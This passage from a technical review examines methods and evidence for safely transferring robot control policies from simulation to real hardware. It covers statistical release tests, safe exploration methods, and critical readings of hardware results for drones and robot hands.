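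Tangri and Calliess limit the effect of large weights by clipping them, replacing any above a fixed maximum with that maximum. In their experiments the maximum was e, about 2.7. Clipping keeps the estimates within a known range, which the test requires, but it can also hide danger.

Suppose the baseline chooses left or right at random at each of ten turns, and the candidate always turns left. Ten left turns in a row lead to a collision with a cost of 1. The baseline turns left all ten times in an average of one run out of 1,024, while the candidate does so in every run. Without clipping, a single collision in 1,024 recorded baseline runs gets a weight of 1,024, and the estimated cost is correctly 1. Clipping reduces the weight to 2.7 and the estimate to about 0.003, which implies a 0.3 percent risk of a collision that is certain to happen.

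The test is therefore reliable only for candidates that behave much like the baseline. During training, Dejavu penalizes the candidate for moving away from the baseline's action probabilities, so the ratios above and below 1 tend to cancel over a run and their product seldom reaches the maximum.

Other methods handle large differences better. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines the weights with predictions from a learned model, and it could accept improved policies that plain importance sampling rejected as too different from the baseline. Tangri and Calliess considered this, but the combined estimates can span a range three times as wide, so more recordings are needed before any candidate can pass. Dejavu is therefore suited to making many small improvements, but poorly suited to replacing a slow walking gait with a completely different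 one.

### Stopping as soon as the data suffice

An average of the reweighted costs would be only a best guess. Dejavu calculates an upper confidence bound, a figure that the candidate's true cost is unlikely to exceed, and releases the candidate if

**upper bound + allowance for costs after the recording ends ≤ cost limit**

The allowance is tiny for long recordings. With a discount of 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, it is about 0.004 after 1,000 steps.

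With an ordinary confidence bound, it would be a mistake to check this condition as recordings arrive and stop when it holds. Such a bound has, say, a 5 percent chance of being wrong at one sample size chosen in advance. If engineers check it after every batch, the chance that it is wrong at least once is higher.

Dejavu uses a bound that holds at every sample size at once. It works like a series of bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, and each recording changes it as follows:

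**new capital = old capital × (1 + λ(m − Y))**

Here Y is the recording's reweighted cost divided by its largest possible value, and m is the cost limit on the same scale. The bettor must fix the stake λ before seeing the recording. The capital grows when Y is below m and shrinks when Y is above it.

If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, the bets break even on average at best. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the betting continues. Reaching a large capital at any point is therefore good evidence that the candidate is safe. In the experiments, Dejavu uses α = 0.01875 for its first test, so it releases the candidate if the capital reaches about 53.

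Even a harmless candidate can need many recordings to pass. In one of the experiments, the cost limit is 5 and the largest possible reweighted cost is about 272. A recording with no cost increases the capital by at most 0.94 percent, so a candidate needs at least 427 such recordings, each 1,000 steps long, to pass.

A candidate whose cost is close to the limit needs many more recordings than one whose cost is well below it. When the estimates vary a lot from one recording to the next, halving the gap between the candidate's cost and the limit roughly quadruples the data required. Dejavu also stops testing candidates early if they are unlikely to pass within the data budget. This rule sometimes rejects a safe candidate, but it cannot release an unsafe one.

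A simulator that understates costs proposes candidates that are close to the limit or over it, which makes the test slower but no less safe. Tangri and Calliess also calculate how far the simulated and real costs could differ. With a discount of 0.99, if the simulator misplaces 1 percent of the probability at every step, the two costs could differ by as much as 99. A bound based on the simulator would be useless for a limit of 5, which is a good argument for using real recordings.

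### Sharing an error allowance among many releases

A company that keeps improving its robots will run the test repeatedly, including after a repair that follows an accident, because the repaired policy is a new release. If every test has a 7.5 percent chance of passing an unsafe policy, the chances can add up to more than 100 percent after 14 tests. The original HCPI paper stated that the chance of error over k rounds was at most twice the chance for one round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to at most k times.

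Dejavu fixes a total allowance for the lifetime of the system, 0.075 in the experiments, and divides it among the tests. The simplest schedule gives the first test half of the total, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on. The sum of these fractions approaches 1 but never exceeds it, however many tests there are.

Each test's share of the error allowance shrinks quickly, though, and that schedule also discards the recordings after each test. Dejavu improves on it by reusing the recordings for the next candidate when it refuses one, and by passing the test's share of the allowance on to the next test when it releases one. Passing the share on is valid because the proof only has to limit the chance of the *first* unsafe release. Before that release, every released policy was safe, so the tests that released them never used up their share.

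| Test | Simplest schedule | Dejavu, if every candidate passes | Dejavu, if it refuses every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0375 | 0.0188 | 0.0188 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0271 | 0.0094 |
| 3 | 0.00625 | 0.0318 | 0.0031 |
| 4 | 0.00375 | 0.0348 | 0.0016 |

During a run of successful releases, the allowance rises towards 0.048 instead of shrinking to zero. A smaller allowance requires more recordings, but the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Cutting the allowance tenfold, from 0.0375 to 0.00375, requires only about 70 percent more recordings.

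The current baseline's recordings can be reused for testing only if nobody uses them, or the results of earlier tests on them, to train or choose a candidate. This condition would be easy to break by accident. For example, if a candidate fails and an engineer concludes that it was too fast and trains a slower one, the engineer has used the test result. The guarantee then no longer applies to the slower policy unless it is tested on new recordings.

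### How Dejavu performed

Tangri and Calliess ran the method 20 times on each of three sim-to-sim tests. In the first, a two-legged figure had to run as fast as possible but was penalised whenever it exceeded 3.21 metres per second. In the second, a robot had to reach a series of goals without entering any of 16 hazard areas. In the third, an agent had to cross a small frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles.

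The team deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic. In the simulator that stood in for the real world, the running figure's motors were 10 to 30 percent stronger than in training, so it could break the speed limit more easily. The robot among the hazards had the same mismatch in motor strength, plus a one-step delay before each action took effect. On the lake, moves succeeded 30 to 40 percent of the time instead of the 50 percent used in training. Candidates trained to just meet the cost limit were therefore likely to exceed it in the stand-in simulator.

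Dejavu was compared with three other methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard algorithm for solving CMDPs, learned directly in the stand-in for the real world and had no release test. SPiDR trained in simulation with its penalty for disagreement between simulators and also had no release test. HCPI trained and tested its candidate policies on recordings from the stand-in.

| Method | Safety | Reward | Steps used in the stand-in world (running task) |
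|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Often deployed policies over the limit | Highest | 10 million |
| SPiDR | Within the limit | Lower than Dejavu | None, apart from tuning |
| HCPI | Within the limit | Barely improved | 9.86 million |
| Dejavu | Within its guarantee | Highest of the safe methods | 9.57 million |

The table shows how much data the guarantee requires. At 50 steps a second, 9.57 million steps is about 53 hours of operation. A fleet of warehouse robots can record that much in a morning, using a policy that would have been running anyway. Collecting it on a single laboratory robot would be a serious burden.

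SPiDR's figure of zero excludes the steps the team used to tune its penalty, when it ran each value in three versions of the stand-in world. HCPI had to train its candidates on 64 recordings at a time, while Dejavu's candidates had millions of simulated steps. HCPI's poor reward therefore reflects weaker candidates as well as a stricter test.

Twenty runs are also too few to confirm Dejavu's guarantee, which limits the chance of *ever* deploying an unsafe policy to 10 percent, with 7.5 percent allotted to the tests and 2.5 percent to the possibility that the initial policy was unsafe. Even if none of the 20 runs had a violation, a rate of up to 13.9 percent would still be plausible. The experiments are consistent with the guarantee, but the main support for it is the proof, which holds only if its assumptions do.

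### What the guarantee assumes

Dejavu has to start from a safe baseline. In two of the experiments, the team checked the initial policy on 256 recordings of its own behaviour, so they had to run it in the environment that stood in for the real world before they knew it was safe. The first robot of a new design would need the same trial, or some other reason to believe its initial policy is safe.

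For Dejavu to approve any new behavior, the baseline also has to vary its actions at random while it works, which is a mild form of exploration in the real world. If the baseline never goes through the doorway quickly, its recordings contain no information about quick passes, and the ratio for a candidate that does so would require dividing by zero.

The proof also assumes that conditions stay the same. The recordings must be independent, start from the same mix of situations and obey the same physics, and the candidate must face those conditions too. Recordings from July are weak evidence of how a candidate will handle icy pavements in January. Thomas and colleagues made the same assumption and warned that the guarantees are only approximate when it fails. Many robots also run continuously and never return to a standard starting point. Tangri and Calliess leave those cases to future work.

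The guarantee's most worrying assumption is that no weight ever reaches the clipping maximum, because some did in the experiments. The retained mass, which is the average weight after clipping, would be 1 if clipping never happened. It was 0.80 in the running task, 0.92 in the hazard task and 0.98 in the frozen lake task.

Tangri and Calliess prove an upper bound on how much cost clipping can hide. As a rough estimate, if the retained mass were 0.80 at every step, clipping could hide a discounted cost of up to 20 in the running task, where the cost limit was 5. It could hide up to 8 in the hazard task, where the limit was also 8, and about 1.3 in the lake task, where the limit was 1.4.

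These are worst cases, in which all the discarded weight belongs to steps with the maximum cost. The weights start near 1 and spread out as a run continues, so the early steps, which count the most, probably lost less weight than average. The true error may well have been small, and the deployed policies did stay within the promised failure rate. But the proof does not cover these three experiments as the team ran them, and an operator with similar figures could not claim the full guarantee.

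An operator could raise the maximum weight so that clipping happens less often, but this would also widen the range of possible estimates. In the running task, raising the maximum from 2.7 to 7.4 would increase the minimum number of cost-free recordings for the first test from 427 to about 1,170, more than the 1,024 the team allowed for each test. Alternatively, the operator could keep each candidate closer to the baseline and accept smaller improvements.

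## Learning from real data when simulation is not enough

Sometimes every candidate policy from the simulator fails the release test, or passes only because it barely differs from the baseline. Engineers can then correct the simulator and train again, let the policy adapt to the real system while it runs, or allow the robot to explore a little in the real world. All three options need real data, and the risk depends on what the robot has to do to collect it.

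### Correcting the simulator

*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) describes a way to trace a failure back to the simulator. The method keeps the policy fixed and identifies which of the simulator's predicted steps account for the difference between simulated and real reward. For the office robot that stalled on a drawer with a hidden catch, it should point to the moment the robot pulls the handle. Engineers then know what kind of data they lack, but only after a failure has occurred.

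*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) presents a method that searches for simulator errors before they cause a failure. It sets up a game in which one side chooses the policy that exposes the simulator's largest errors, and the other side retrains the simulator to remove them. The paper proves that finding this policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the simulator's error as the reward. The policy also shows where to collect more data.

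Those may be the worst places to send a robot that can do damage, as with the missing barrier in Yu and colleagues' example. The paper leaves for future work cases where engineers cannot freely choose where to sample.

People can supply safer data. In TRANSIC, a system that Kim and colleagues describe, a person corrects the robot as it works, which helps repair unmodelled errors. *Physical AI* reports that training on both real demonstrations and simulated data raised average success on six real tasks from 45 to 83 percent, though higher success doesn't establish safety.

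### Transferring policies that explore

Engineers usually transfer the policy that best solves the task in simulation. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that when this policy fails in the real world, they should use the simulator to train policies that explore well and transfer those instead. For example, a robot trained in a slightly wrong simulator may learn the wrong movements for hammering a nail, but touching the nail in many different ways takes much less precision. The data from those touches can then teach the robot to hammer.

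A kind of combination lock illustrates the argument. At each step the robot chooses between two actions, and it opens the lock only by choosing the same correct action every time. The simulator models the lock correctly but is wrong about what lies behind it, so the best policy in simulation always chooses the other action. In the real world, the best policy is to open the lock.

If opening a lock takes ten correct two-way choices in a row, a robot that acts at random opens it about once in 1,024 attempts. With 20 choices, it needs about a million attempts. Starting from the simulator's best policy is even worse. If the robot follows that policy 90 percent of the time and acts at random otherwise, it gets each choice right only 5 percent of the time and opens the ten-choice lock about once in ten trillion attempts. But a set of policies trained to reach every part of the simulator will include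 one that opens the real lock on the first attempt.

Wagenmaker and colleagues extend this to a theorem, which has four main assumptions:

- The simulator and the world differ only in how one state leads to the next. For every state and action, the simulator misplaces at most a share ε of the probability.
- In both, a list of d numbers, called features, captures everything about a state and action that affects what happens next. Engineers know the simulator's features but not the real ones.
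- In the simulator, some policy can produce data about every direction in the space of features. A number q measures how well the hardest direction can be covered.
- The functions that the robot uses to predict future reward are flexible enough to remain accurate when it plans backwards one step at a time.

The simulator must also satisfy

**ε ≤ q / (64 × d × H × A³)**

where H is the number of steps in a run and A is the number of available actions. The robot can then get as close as desired to the best real policy, and the number of real runs it needs grows as a power of H. With random exploration or direct transfer, the number can grow exponentially, as it does for the lock.

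The condition on ε is very strict. For a task with four features, four actions and ten steps, the simulator may misplace at most about 1.5 millionths of the probability at each step, even if q is as high as possible. With such an accurate simulator, direct transfer already performs well. A standard result, the simulation lemma, limits its loss to 2H²ε, which under the theorem's condition is never more than about 0.1 percent of the largest possible reward. The theorem therefore proves a saving only in the runs needed to close a very small gap. The number of runs it guarantees to be enough is also very large. It is proportional to H¹⁶, where H is the task's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 65,536. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether the condition on ε is necessary.

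The evidence for using the method with a poor simulator therefore comes from the experiments. The practical version trains a group of policies in simulation, rewarding each one partly for doing the task and partly for behaving differently from the others. These policies collect data on the real robot, and a standard learning algorithm uses the data to train a new policy for the task.

In one sim-to-sim test, a robot had to touch a hanging ball with the tip of a chopstick. The transferred task policy never touched the ball, so it earned no reward and the robot learned nothing. The exploration policies touched it occasionally, which was enough for the robot to learn the task. In another test, a robot arm had to hammer a nail whose position and stiffness were well outside the training range. Directly transferring the task policy led to some learning, but it was slower and reached a lower success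 rate than using the exploration policies.

The team also tried the method on a real Franka arm, which had to push a puck from the centre of a table to the edge. They trained 15 exploration policies for 20 million steps in simulation, with the table's friction randomized. When these policies collected the data on the real arm, it learned the task in all six runs. When the team transferred the task policy and kept training it on the real arm, the policy failed in all six runs. Six runs per method is a small sample, but the difference is too large to plausibly be luck.

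### Fewer trials can still mean more harm

These results are about data efficiency. Wagenmaker and colleagues study a problem with a reward but no cost, budget or forbidden states, and in their theorem a run that breaks the robot counts the same as any other run.

Learning from fewer runs can reduce harm if each run doesn't become much more dangerous. Suppose a cautious robot needs 10,000 runs to learn a task and has an accident in one run in 10,000. It will have about one accident while learning. A robot that explores widely might need only 100 runs, but if it has an accident in one run in ten, it will have about ten accidents. Policies trained to reach every part of the simulator will also reach the dangerous parts unless something stops them.

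The random actions are a further problem. In the theorem's algorithm, each exploration policy runs for a number of steps and then the robot acts at random. Engineers can't remove this stage, because the real system may have important features that the simulator lacks. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, without random actions, a policy that covers the simulator thoroughly may never collect the data needed to find the best real policy.

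Some robots, such as an arm that slides a puck around a table, can explore this way with little risk. For more dangerous robots, engineers could keep a shield running during exploration, as Hsu and colleagues did in their laboratory stage. But the shield would keep the robot out of some states, so the theorem would no longer guarantee that the robot learns the best policy.

### SafeAPT: choosing each real trial for safety

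*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) sets a stricter requirement that every trial on the real robot should be safe, including those it makes while learning. In one task, a kind of hockey, a robot arm must hit a puck so that it slides to a target and stays at least 10 centimetres from the edge of the table. The robot doesn't know how slippery the table is.

The program first uses the simulator to build a repertoire, a large collection of policies that send the puck to different places. It divides the table into cells and tries each policy under several simulated levels of friction. It records the puck's average stopping place and the policy's worst safety score, which here is the puck's smallest distance from an edge. If two policies send the puck to the same cell, the program keeps the safer one. It then makes small random changes to the policies it has kept and repeats the process.

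On the real robot, SafeAPT uses one statistical model to predict each policy's reward and another to predict its safety. Both models start from the simulated results and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. After each real trial, SafeAPT corrects both models, which also changes their predictions for policies that send the puck to nearby places.

To choose the next trial, SafeAPT calculates a cautious estimate of each policy's safety:

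**cautious estimate = predicted safety − κ × uncertainty**

If this estimate is below the safety limit, SafeAPT rules out the policy. From the remaining policies, it picks the one with the highest expected improvement over the best reward so far. Kaushik and colleagues call this rule expected safe improvement.

In a simulated example, a spacecraft had to hover 100 metres above an asteroid of unknown gravity without ever dropping below 40 metres. SafeAPT first chose a policy that hovered at around 200 metres, because its predictions for lower hovering were too uncertain. As the trials reduced that uncertainty, it chose policies that hovered lower, until it reached 100 metres.

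The constant κ sets the level of caution. If the safety model is accurate, κ = 2 limits the chance of a violation to 2.3 percent per trial. Over 15 independent trials at that limit, the chance of at least one violation would be about 29 percent. Setting κ = 3 would lower that chance to about 2 percent, but the robot would rule out more policies that might have been safe and better.

On the hockey task, Kaushik and colleagues compared SafeAPT with two reduced versions of itself and with a method that searches for a safe policy without a simulated repertoire. The table gives the average number of violations per experiment.

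| Method | Simulated hockey (20 trials) | Real hockey (15 trials) | Best real reward before a violation (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.07 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Safety predictions never corrected | 15.73 | 4.4 | 0.89 |
| Repertoire made with one level of friction | 0.73 | 3.0 | 0.79 |
| No repertoire | 1.27 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The version that never corrected its safety predictions had the same repertoire as SafeAPT, in which every policy was chosen for its safety across a range of frictions. It still broke the limit in nearly a third of its real trials. On the real table, it was less safe than the method with no repertoire. Little more than two minutes of real data, from 15 trials of nine seconds each, made a large difference.

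The real-world experiment tested eight repertoires in 120 trials, with no violations. If the trials were independent, this would rule out violation rates above about 2.5 percent. But all the trials used the same table, so they provide little evidence about other surfaces.

SafeAPT also chooses its first trial without real data, so that trial's safety depends on the simulated results and on how much uncertainty the engineers assume. Kaushik and colleagues assume that the real friction is within the simulated range, and their limit on the chance of a violation holds only if the safety model correctly describes both the average score and its spread. SafeAPT runs each chosen policy to the end, so it can detect a mistake only after the puck has gone too far.

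### Inferring the real system while relaxing caution

A robot can estimate what kind of world it is in and adjust its behaviour, instead of choosing between finished policies. Han and Feng (2026) argue in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* that no fixed policy can suit every world. For example, a car that sees the same gap ahead on a dry road and on an icy one should brake sooner on the ice, and a policy that can't tell the roads apart will brake at the wrong time on at least one of them.

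In this method, a neural network called an encoder takes recent steps of real operation and summarizes the system's hidden properties in a short list of numbers. The policy uses this list along with its usual observations. The robot adapts even though the network's weights stay fixed after training.

Early estimates may be poor, so the robot begins cautiously. The method predicts a distribution of possible costs for each action, and a setting η controls how much of the low-cost end it ignores. At η = 0 it averages all outcomes, while at η = 0.9 it averages only the costliest tenth, which makes risky actions look worse. The method lowers η as the robot collects data.

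Han and Feng prove that, without the extra caution,

**real cost ≤ d + L × ε(N)**

where d is the cost budget, ε(N) is the expected error in the list of hidden properties after N observed steps, and L is the most that the cost can change per unit of error. The robot stays within budget if its extra caution reduces the cost by at least L × ε(N). Suppose the budget is 10 and L × ε(N) is 4 at first. The caution then has to save 4 units of cost. If better estimates later reduce the error term to 1, it has to save only 1.

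They also prove that a suitable η exists once the robot has observed enough steps. But the theorem doesn't specify how many steps are enough, and it gives no guarantee before that point, when the robot knows least about the world. In practice, they use simulations to estimate the error after each number of steps, and choose η, including its starting value, based on those estimates.

The proof assumes that the real system falls within the distribution of simulated systems used in training, so the robot only has to identify which kind of system it is dealing with. If the real system falls outside that distribution, the encoder can still describe it only in terms of the simulated ones. For example, it might represent a drawer with a hidden catch as a drawer with a lot of friction. The encoder also combines evidence in a way that makes its estimate look more precise with every step, even if the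 evidence from different steps conflicts. The robot would therefore become less cautious while the estimate was still wrong.

Han and Feng tested the method in simulation on a navigation task with hazards and a car-following task. They used 64 new environments, some with conditions outside the training distribution.

| Method | Navigation cost (budget 10) | Navigation reward | Driving cost (budget 20) | Driving reward |
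|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 365 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 | 405 |
| One training simulator | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 | 284 |

Their method was the only one to meet both cost budgets. On the navigation task, it earned much less reward than domain randomization, whose cost was more than three times the limit. The driving rewards varied so much between runs that the differences between methods mean little. In the navigation task, the average cost stayed within budget even in the environments least like those used in training, so the method can tolerate some departure from its main assumption. Without the initial caution, the cost started above the limit and fell below it only as the estimates improved.

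Caution can also slow learning. A car that always brakes gently gets little information about the road's grip, so it may collect thousands of observations without learning how it would stop in an emergency. Han and Feng consider only a real system that is unknown but fixed. They leave sudden changes for future work, but a dry road could turn icy after the car has already become less cautious.

### The case for some real exploration

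A robot can't learn from ordinary operation about actions it never takes. This also limits the release test by Tangri and Calliess. If nobody ever tries an action, the robot may keep a large safety margin forever, even if the action is harmless. A mechanism missing from the simulation, such as the catch on the drawer, may also stay hidden until the robot touches it.

Wendl and colleagues let the robot explore within limits. It favours actions that might turn out well, while a cautious fallback policy stands ready to take over. They prove that the robot stays safe throughout learning and eventually reaches an optimal policy. For these guarantees to hold, engineers must supply a fallback policy that is safe and a model of the robot whose uncertainty estimates aren't too low.

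In *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues aim to learn as much about an unknown system as safe policies allow. Their robot heads for states where it should learn the most but follows only plans that are safe under pessimistic predictions. It may never reach those states, but it keeps learning along the way. Neither this method nor Wendl and colleagues' needs the random actions that Wagenmaker and colleagues' theorem depends on.

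How much exploration is acceptable depends mostly on where it happens and who could get hurt. In the hockey experiment, a row of wooden cubes marked the safety boundary, so a mistake could do little harm. A delivery robot can similarly practise braking in an empty yard and learn a lot about its tyres and motors. But it can't learn there how pedestrians will react to it, and no one can make a crowded pavement as safe for mistakes as an empty yard. For that part of the reality gap, the robot may have to learn by operating cautiously among people, even though this is slower.

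*Physical AI* recommends that evaluations report the adaptation budget, meaning how much real-world experience a method used to adapt. For safety, they should also report the harm done while collecting that experience. Two robots may have equally safe final policies even though one broke the safety limit dozens of times while learning and the other never did.

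## Judging the evidence from robot hardware

Trials on a real robot are the most direct evidence about a policy trained in simulation, but they are easy to misread. A 90 percent success rate might come from ten runs or three hundred, and from a robot that walked freely or one attached to a safety cable. It also might not reflect whether the robot did any harm.

### How to read a hardware result

The number of trials matters most when none of them fail, because ten clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of 26 percent. A large number can also mislead if many of the trials are repeats. *ArtManip* (2026) tested a robot hand trained in simulation by having it open and close real objects with moving parts in 300 trials, five with each of 60 grasps. Seven grasps failed every time, which accounted for 35 of the 43 failures. Repeating a bad grasp added very little information, so the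 experiment is closer to 60 trials than 300 as evidence about grasps the hand has never tried.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Sample, Simulate, Select* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid performed 177 movements that a program had generated from written descriptions and screened in a simulator. Every trial ended with the robot standing, but the operator judged 21 of the movements unstable or wrong, including 15 jumps in which the robot never left the ground. The failure rate is zero if only falls count, and 12 percent if the robot must also perform the movement properly.

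A tether or a person standing by can hide how bad a failure would have been. In *Standing Tall* (2025), a study of fall prediction, researchers pushed the two-legged robot Digit with a pole. A slack cable connected the robot to an overhead frame, and the motors lost power as soon as the system detected a fall. These precautions are sensible, and a slack cable hardly affects a robot that stays upright. But the trials can't show how much damage a fall would do, or whether the robot might have regained its balance. The G1's results are more convincing because, although it also had a support frame, it recovered from every wobble without putting weight on the frame.

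Conditions on the real machine may differ from those in simulation for mundane reasons. The simulated pushes on Digit landed in the middle of its back, but the real robot's computer is there, so the researchers pushed it somewhere else. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which compares policies for a robot arm, every policy did 9 to 31 percentage points better in simulation than in reality. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones. The team attributes this gap mostly to the real bin, which was much lighter than the simulated one and moved when the robot touched it.

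Finally, studies differ in whether they measure safety separately from task success. Lou and colleagues counted both hazards and successes in their 75 real trials of SafeLoop, and As and colleagues also measured safety separately in their SPiDR trials. *Physical AI* recommends treating safety and reliance on human help as separate measures, because a robot can improve on one and get worse on the other. For example, a robot that stops asking for help needs less supervision but may be more dangerous.

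### A quadrotor among obstacles

In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained a quadrotor to fly between four vertical cylinders at about 1 metre per second. They limited a smoothed maximum of the cost during the flight, instead of the total cost used in a CMDP. The smoothed maximum almost perfectly separated flights with a collision from those without, while the total cost separated them poorly.

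In the training simulator, the drone reached its goal in all 10,240 test flights and entered an obstacle in 0.44 percent of them. The team then moved the policy to Gazebo, a second simulator with more detailed physics and a separate low-level flight controller. Over 100 flights there, the error in following the commanded speed rose by only 13 percent, but the deepest incursion into an obstacle rose on average from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres. The worst was 97.1 millimetres.

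Given the figures for incursion depth, at least 43 percent of the flights in Gazebo must have entered an obstacle. The depths had a standard deviation of 21.7 millimetres, and a few deep incursions among many clean flights would have produced a much wider spread.

The team repeated a tenth of these test cases, or about ten flights, on a real quadrotor and recorded no incursions. If the real drone had entered obstacles as often as the one in Gazebo, the chance of ten clean flights in a row would have been less than 1 percent. The real drone therefore probably entered obstacles less often than the simulated one, unless the team repeated the easier cases. But it still flew close to them. Its smoothed maximum cost averaged 0.836, compared with 0.863 in Gazebo, and by the team's formula a flight with a cost of 0.836 passes within about 4.5 centimetres of an obstacle.

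A second real course was harder, with gaps between the cylinders as narrow as 1.01 metres, compared with at least 1.4 metres in training. The drone flew 12 legs and reached all 12 goals, but on one leg it went 8 centimetres into an obstacle, so describing the real flights as free of incursions would be wrong.

An incursion also doesn't necessarily mean a crash. The policy avoided virtual cylinders, which physical objects represented on the course. The team measured distance from the drone's centre of mass, so whether a propeller would hit something depends on how much wider the virtual cylinder is than the real object. Sensing was also easy, because a motion-capture system helped to track the drone and the team supplied the position and size of every obstacle. The flights tested differences in how the drone moves, but provide almost no evidence about how it would cope if it had to find obstacles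 by camera.

Tan and colleagues suggest compensating for the difference between the simulators by training with obstacles slightly larger than the real ones. A margin of 10 centimetres would be deeper than every incursion in Gazebo and on the real course. It would be a reasonable allowance for sensor noise and a slow flight controller in similar scenes, but the next Gazebo flight would still have about a 1 percent chance of a deeper incursion than any in the previous 100.

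The same margin would not be enough in a more crowded scene. When the team doubled the number of obstacles and allowed gaps as small as half a metre, one flight in twenty went at least 19 centimetres into an obstacle, even in the original simulator with no reality gap. A 10-centimetre margin around each obstacle would also shrink a half-metre gap to 30 centimetres. No margin around known obstacles helps if an obstacle is missing from the map or the position estimate is wrong by half a metre.

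A more cautious policy was not necessarily the simpler solution, because a large clearance in one setting did not guarantee safety in another. In the original scenes, a rival policy that treated collisions as an ordinary penalty stayed at least 66 centimetres from every obstacle in 95 percent of flights, so an extra error of 10 centimetres would rarely have mattered. In the crowded scenes, it reached only 58 percent of its goals, compared with 99 percent for the new policy, and its incursions were deeper.

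### Robot hands

Robot hands are a demanding test of simulation because almost everything they do involves contact. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI gave its best policy ten attempts at a sequence of 43 moves, equivalent to solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. The hand finished the sequence twice and got at least halfway six times. A trial ended if the hand dropped the cube or spent about two minutes on one move. These results relied on a special cube that measured the angles of its faces. When the system estimated those angles from camera images instead, the hand got halfway twice and never finished.

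Wear was a constant problem. The team redesigned parts of the hand that kept breaking, and a larger wrist pulley made one tendon (a cable that moves a joint) last more than three times as long. They also set the motors' torque limits manually to prevent damage.

After these changes, they retested a policy from an earlier project that turned a block to a series of target positions. Its average on the real hand fell from 18.8 successes per trial to 4.0, while its average in simulation fell much less, from 43.4 to 33.8. Both the hand and the simulator had changed, so these results can't show how much of the drop came from the hardware. But an operator who repairs or upgrades a robot shouldn't assume that earlier test results still apply.

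Failure rates in 2026 studies of robot hands vary widely with the task. In *Video2Sim2Real* (2026), a hand learned seven skills from human videos and simulated practice, and it rarely failed. The hand in *Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* (2026) had to grasp and lift objects by touch alone, and it failed most of the time. Failure rates were between these two in *DexHOT* (2026), where a hand changes its grip on an object, and *HANDFUL* (2026), where a hand holds one object while doing something else, such as pressing a button.

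| Study | Real trials | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Video2Sim2Real* | 70 | 4% |
| *ArtManip* | 300 | 14% |
| *DexHOT* | 200 | 38.5% |
| *HANDFUL* | 75 | 55% |
| *Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* | 100 | 73% |

Contact problems are the most commonly diagnosed cause of failure. In blind grasping, 35 of the 73 failures were slips during lifting. Smooth and rounded objects were the hardest to hold, because a small error in friction or contact point can decide whether the grasp succeeds. The seven grasps that always failed in *ArtManip* touched the object near the edge of the fingertip pad, where there was little room for it to slide. In *HANDFUL*, the hand typically failed during the second action, often by dropping the object it was already holding.

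Sensing also causes problems. *SynManDex* (2026) reports that the real hand's approach shifted when something hid an object's handle or when part of the depth camera's data was missing. In *Video2Sim2Real*, a comparison method that learned only by imitation succeeded in 2 of 35 real trials, partly because the real depth data differed from the simulated data. Concern about wear on the hand limited how much evidence the team collected, so each comparison method got only five trials per task, half as many as the main method.

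Some of the failures in blind grasping were emergency stops, triggered when the arm reached a built-in safety limit. An emergency stop lowers the success rate as much as a missed grasp does, but it matters more for safety. A missed grasp is usually harmless, while an emergency stop means that the policy commanded something dangerous and a separate safeguard prevented it.

### Racing drones

Racing drones are supposed to touch few objects, and their diagnosed failures have more to do with sensing. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first drone to beat human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three of them. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. It therefore collided with something in at least 32 percent of its races. Swift's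 record is good for racing, but its collision rate would be far too high for a delivery drone.

Swift's training also used some real data. The team first flew a simulator-trained policy using motion capture, recorded how the drone's real movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, and added those differences to the simulator for further training. The differences were specific to that drone and track. Swift's vision system relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. Swift also had no information about its opponent and was not trained to recover from a crash.

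*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that beat other autonomous drones and human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers allowed no motion capture, and the drone flew using one camera and a motion sensor. The team trained several policies in simulation, some faster and some more cautious. The most reliable one completed 38 of 43 flights, and the one that won the time trial completed five of seven.

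Simulation predicted the drones' speed much better than their safety. Real lap times closely matched simulated ones, but crash rates did not, because the simulator left out errors in estimating the drone's position from camera images. In simulation, all the policies finished about 90 percent of their flights, so comparing simulated crash rates would have hidden most of the difference between the fast and cautious policies.

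Bahnam and colleagues traced the crashes to quite specific causes:

- In hard turns, acceleration and vibration exceeded the motion sensor's limit of 16 times gravity. Its readings became badly wrong, and the drone lost track of where it was. This caused both crashes of the policy that won the time trial.
- Under high thrust, a camera cable bent and touched other electronics, which corrupted the images. Over ten flights, this spoiled between 8 and 75 percent of the pictures, and two of the flights ended in crashes.
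- In a race with four autonomous drones, the drone flew into a slower one because it had no way of detecting other aircraft.

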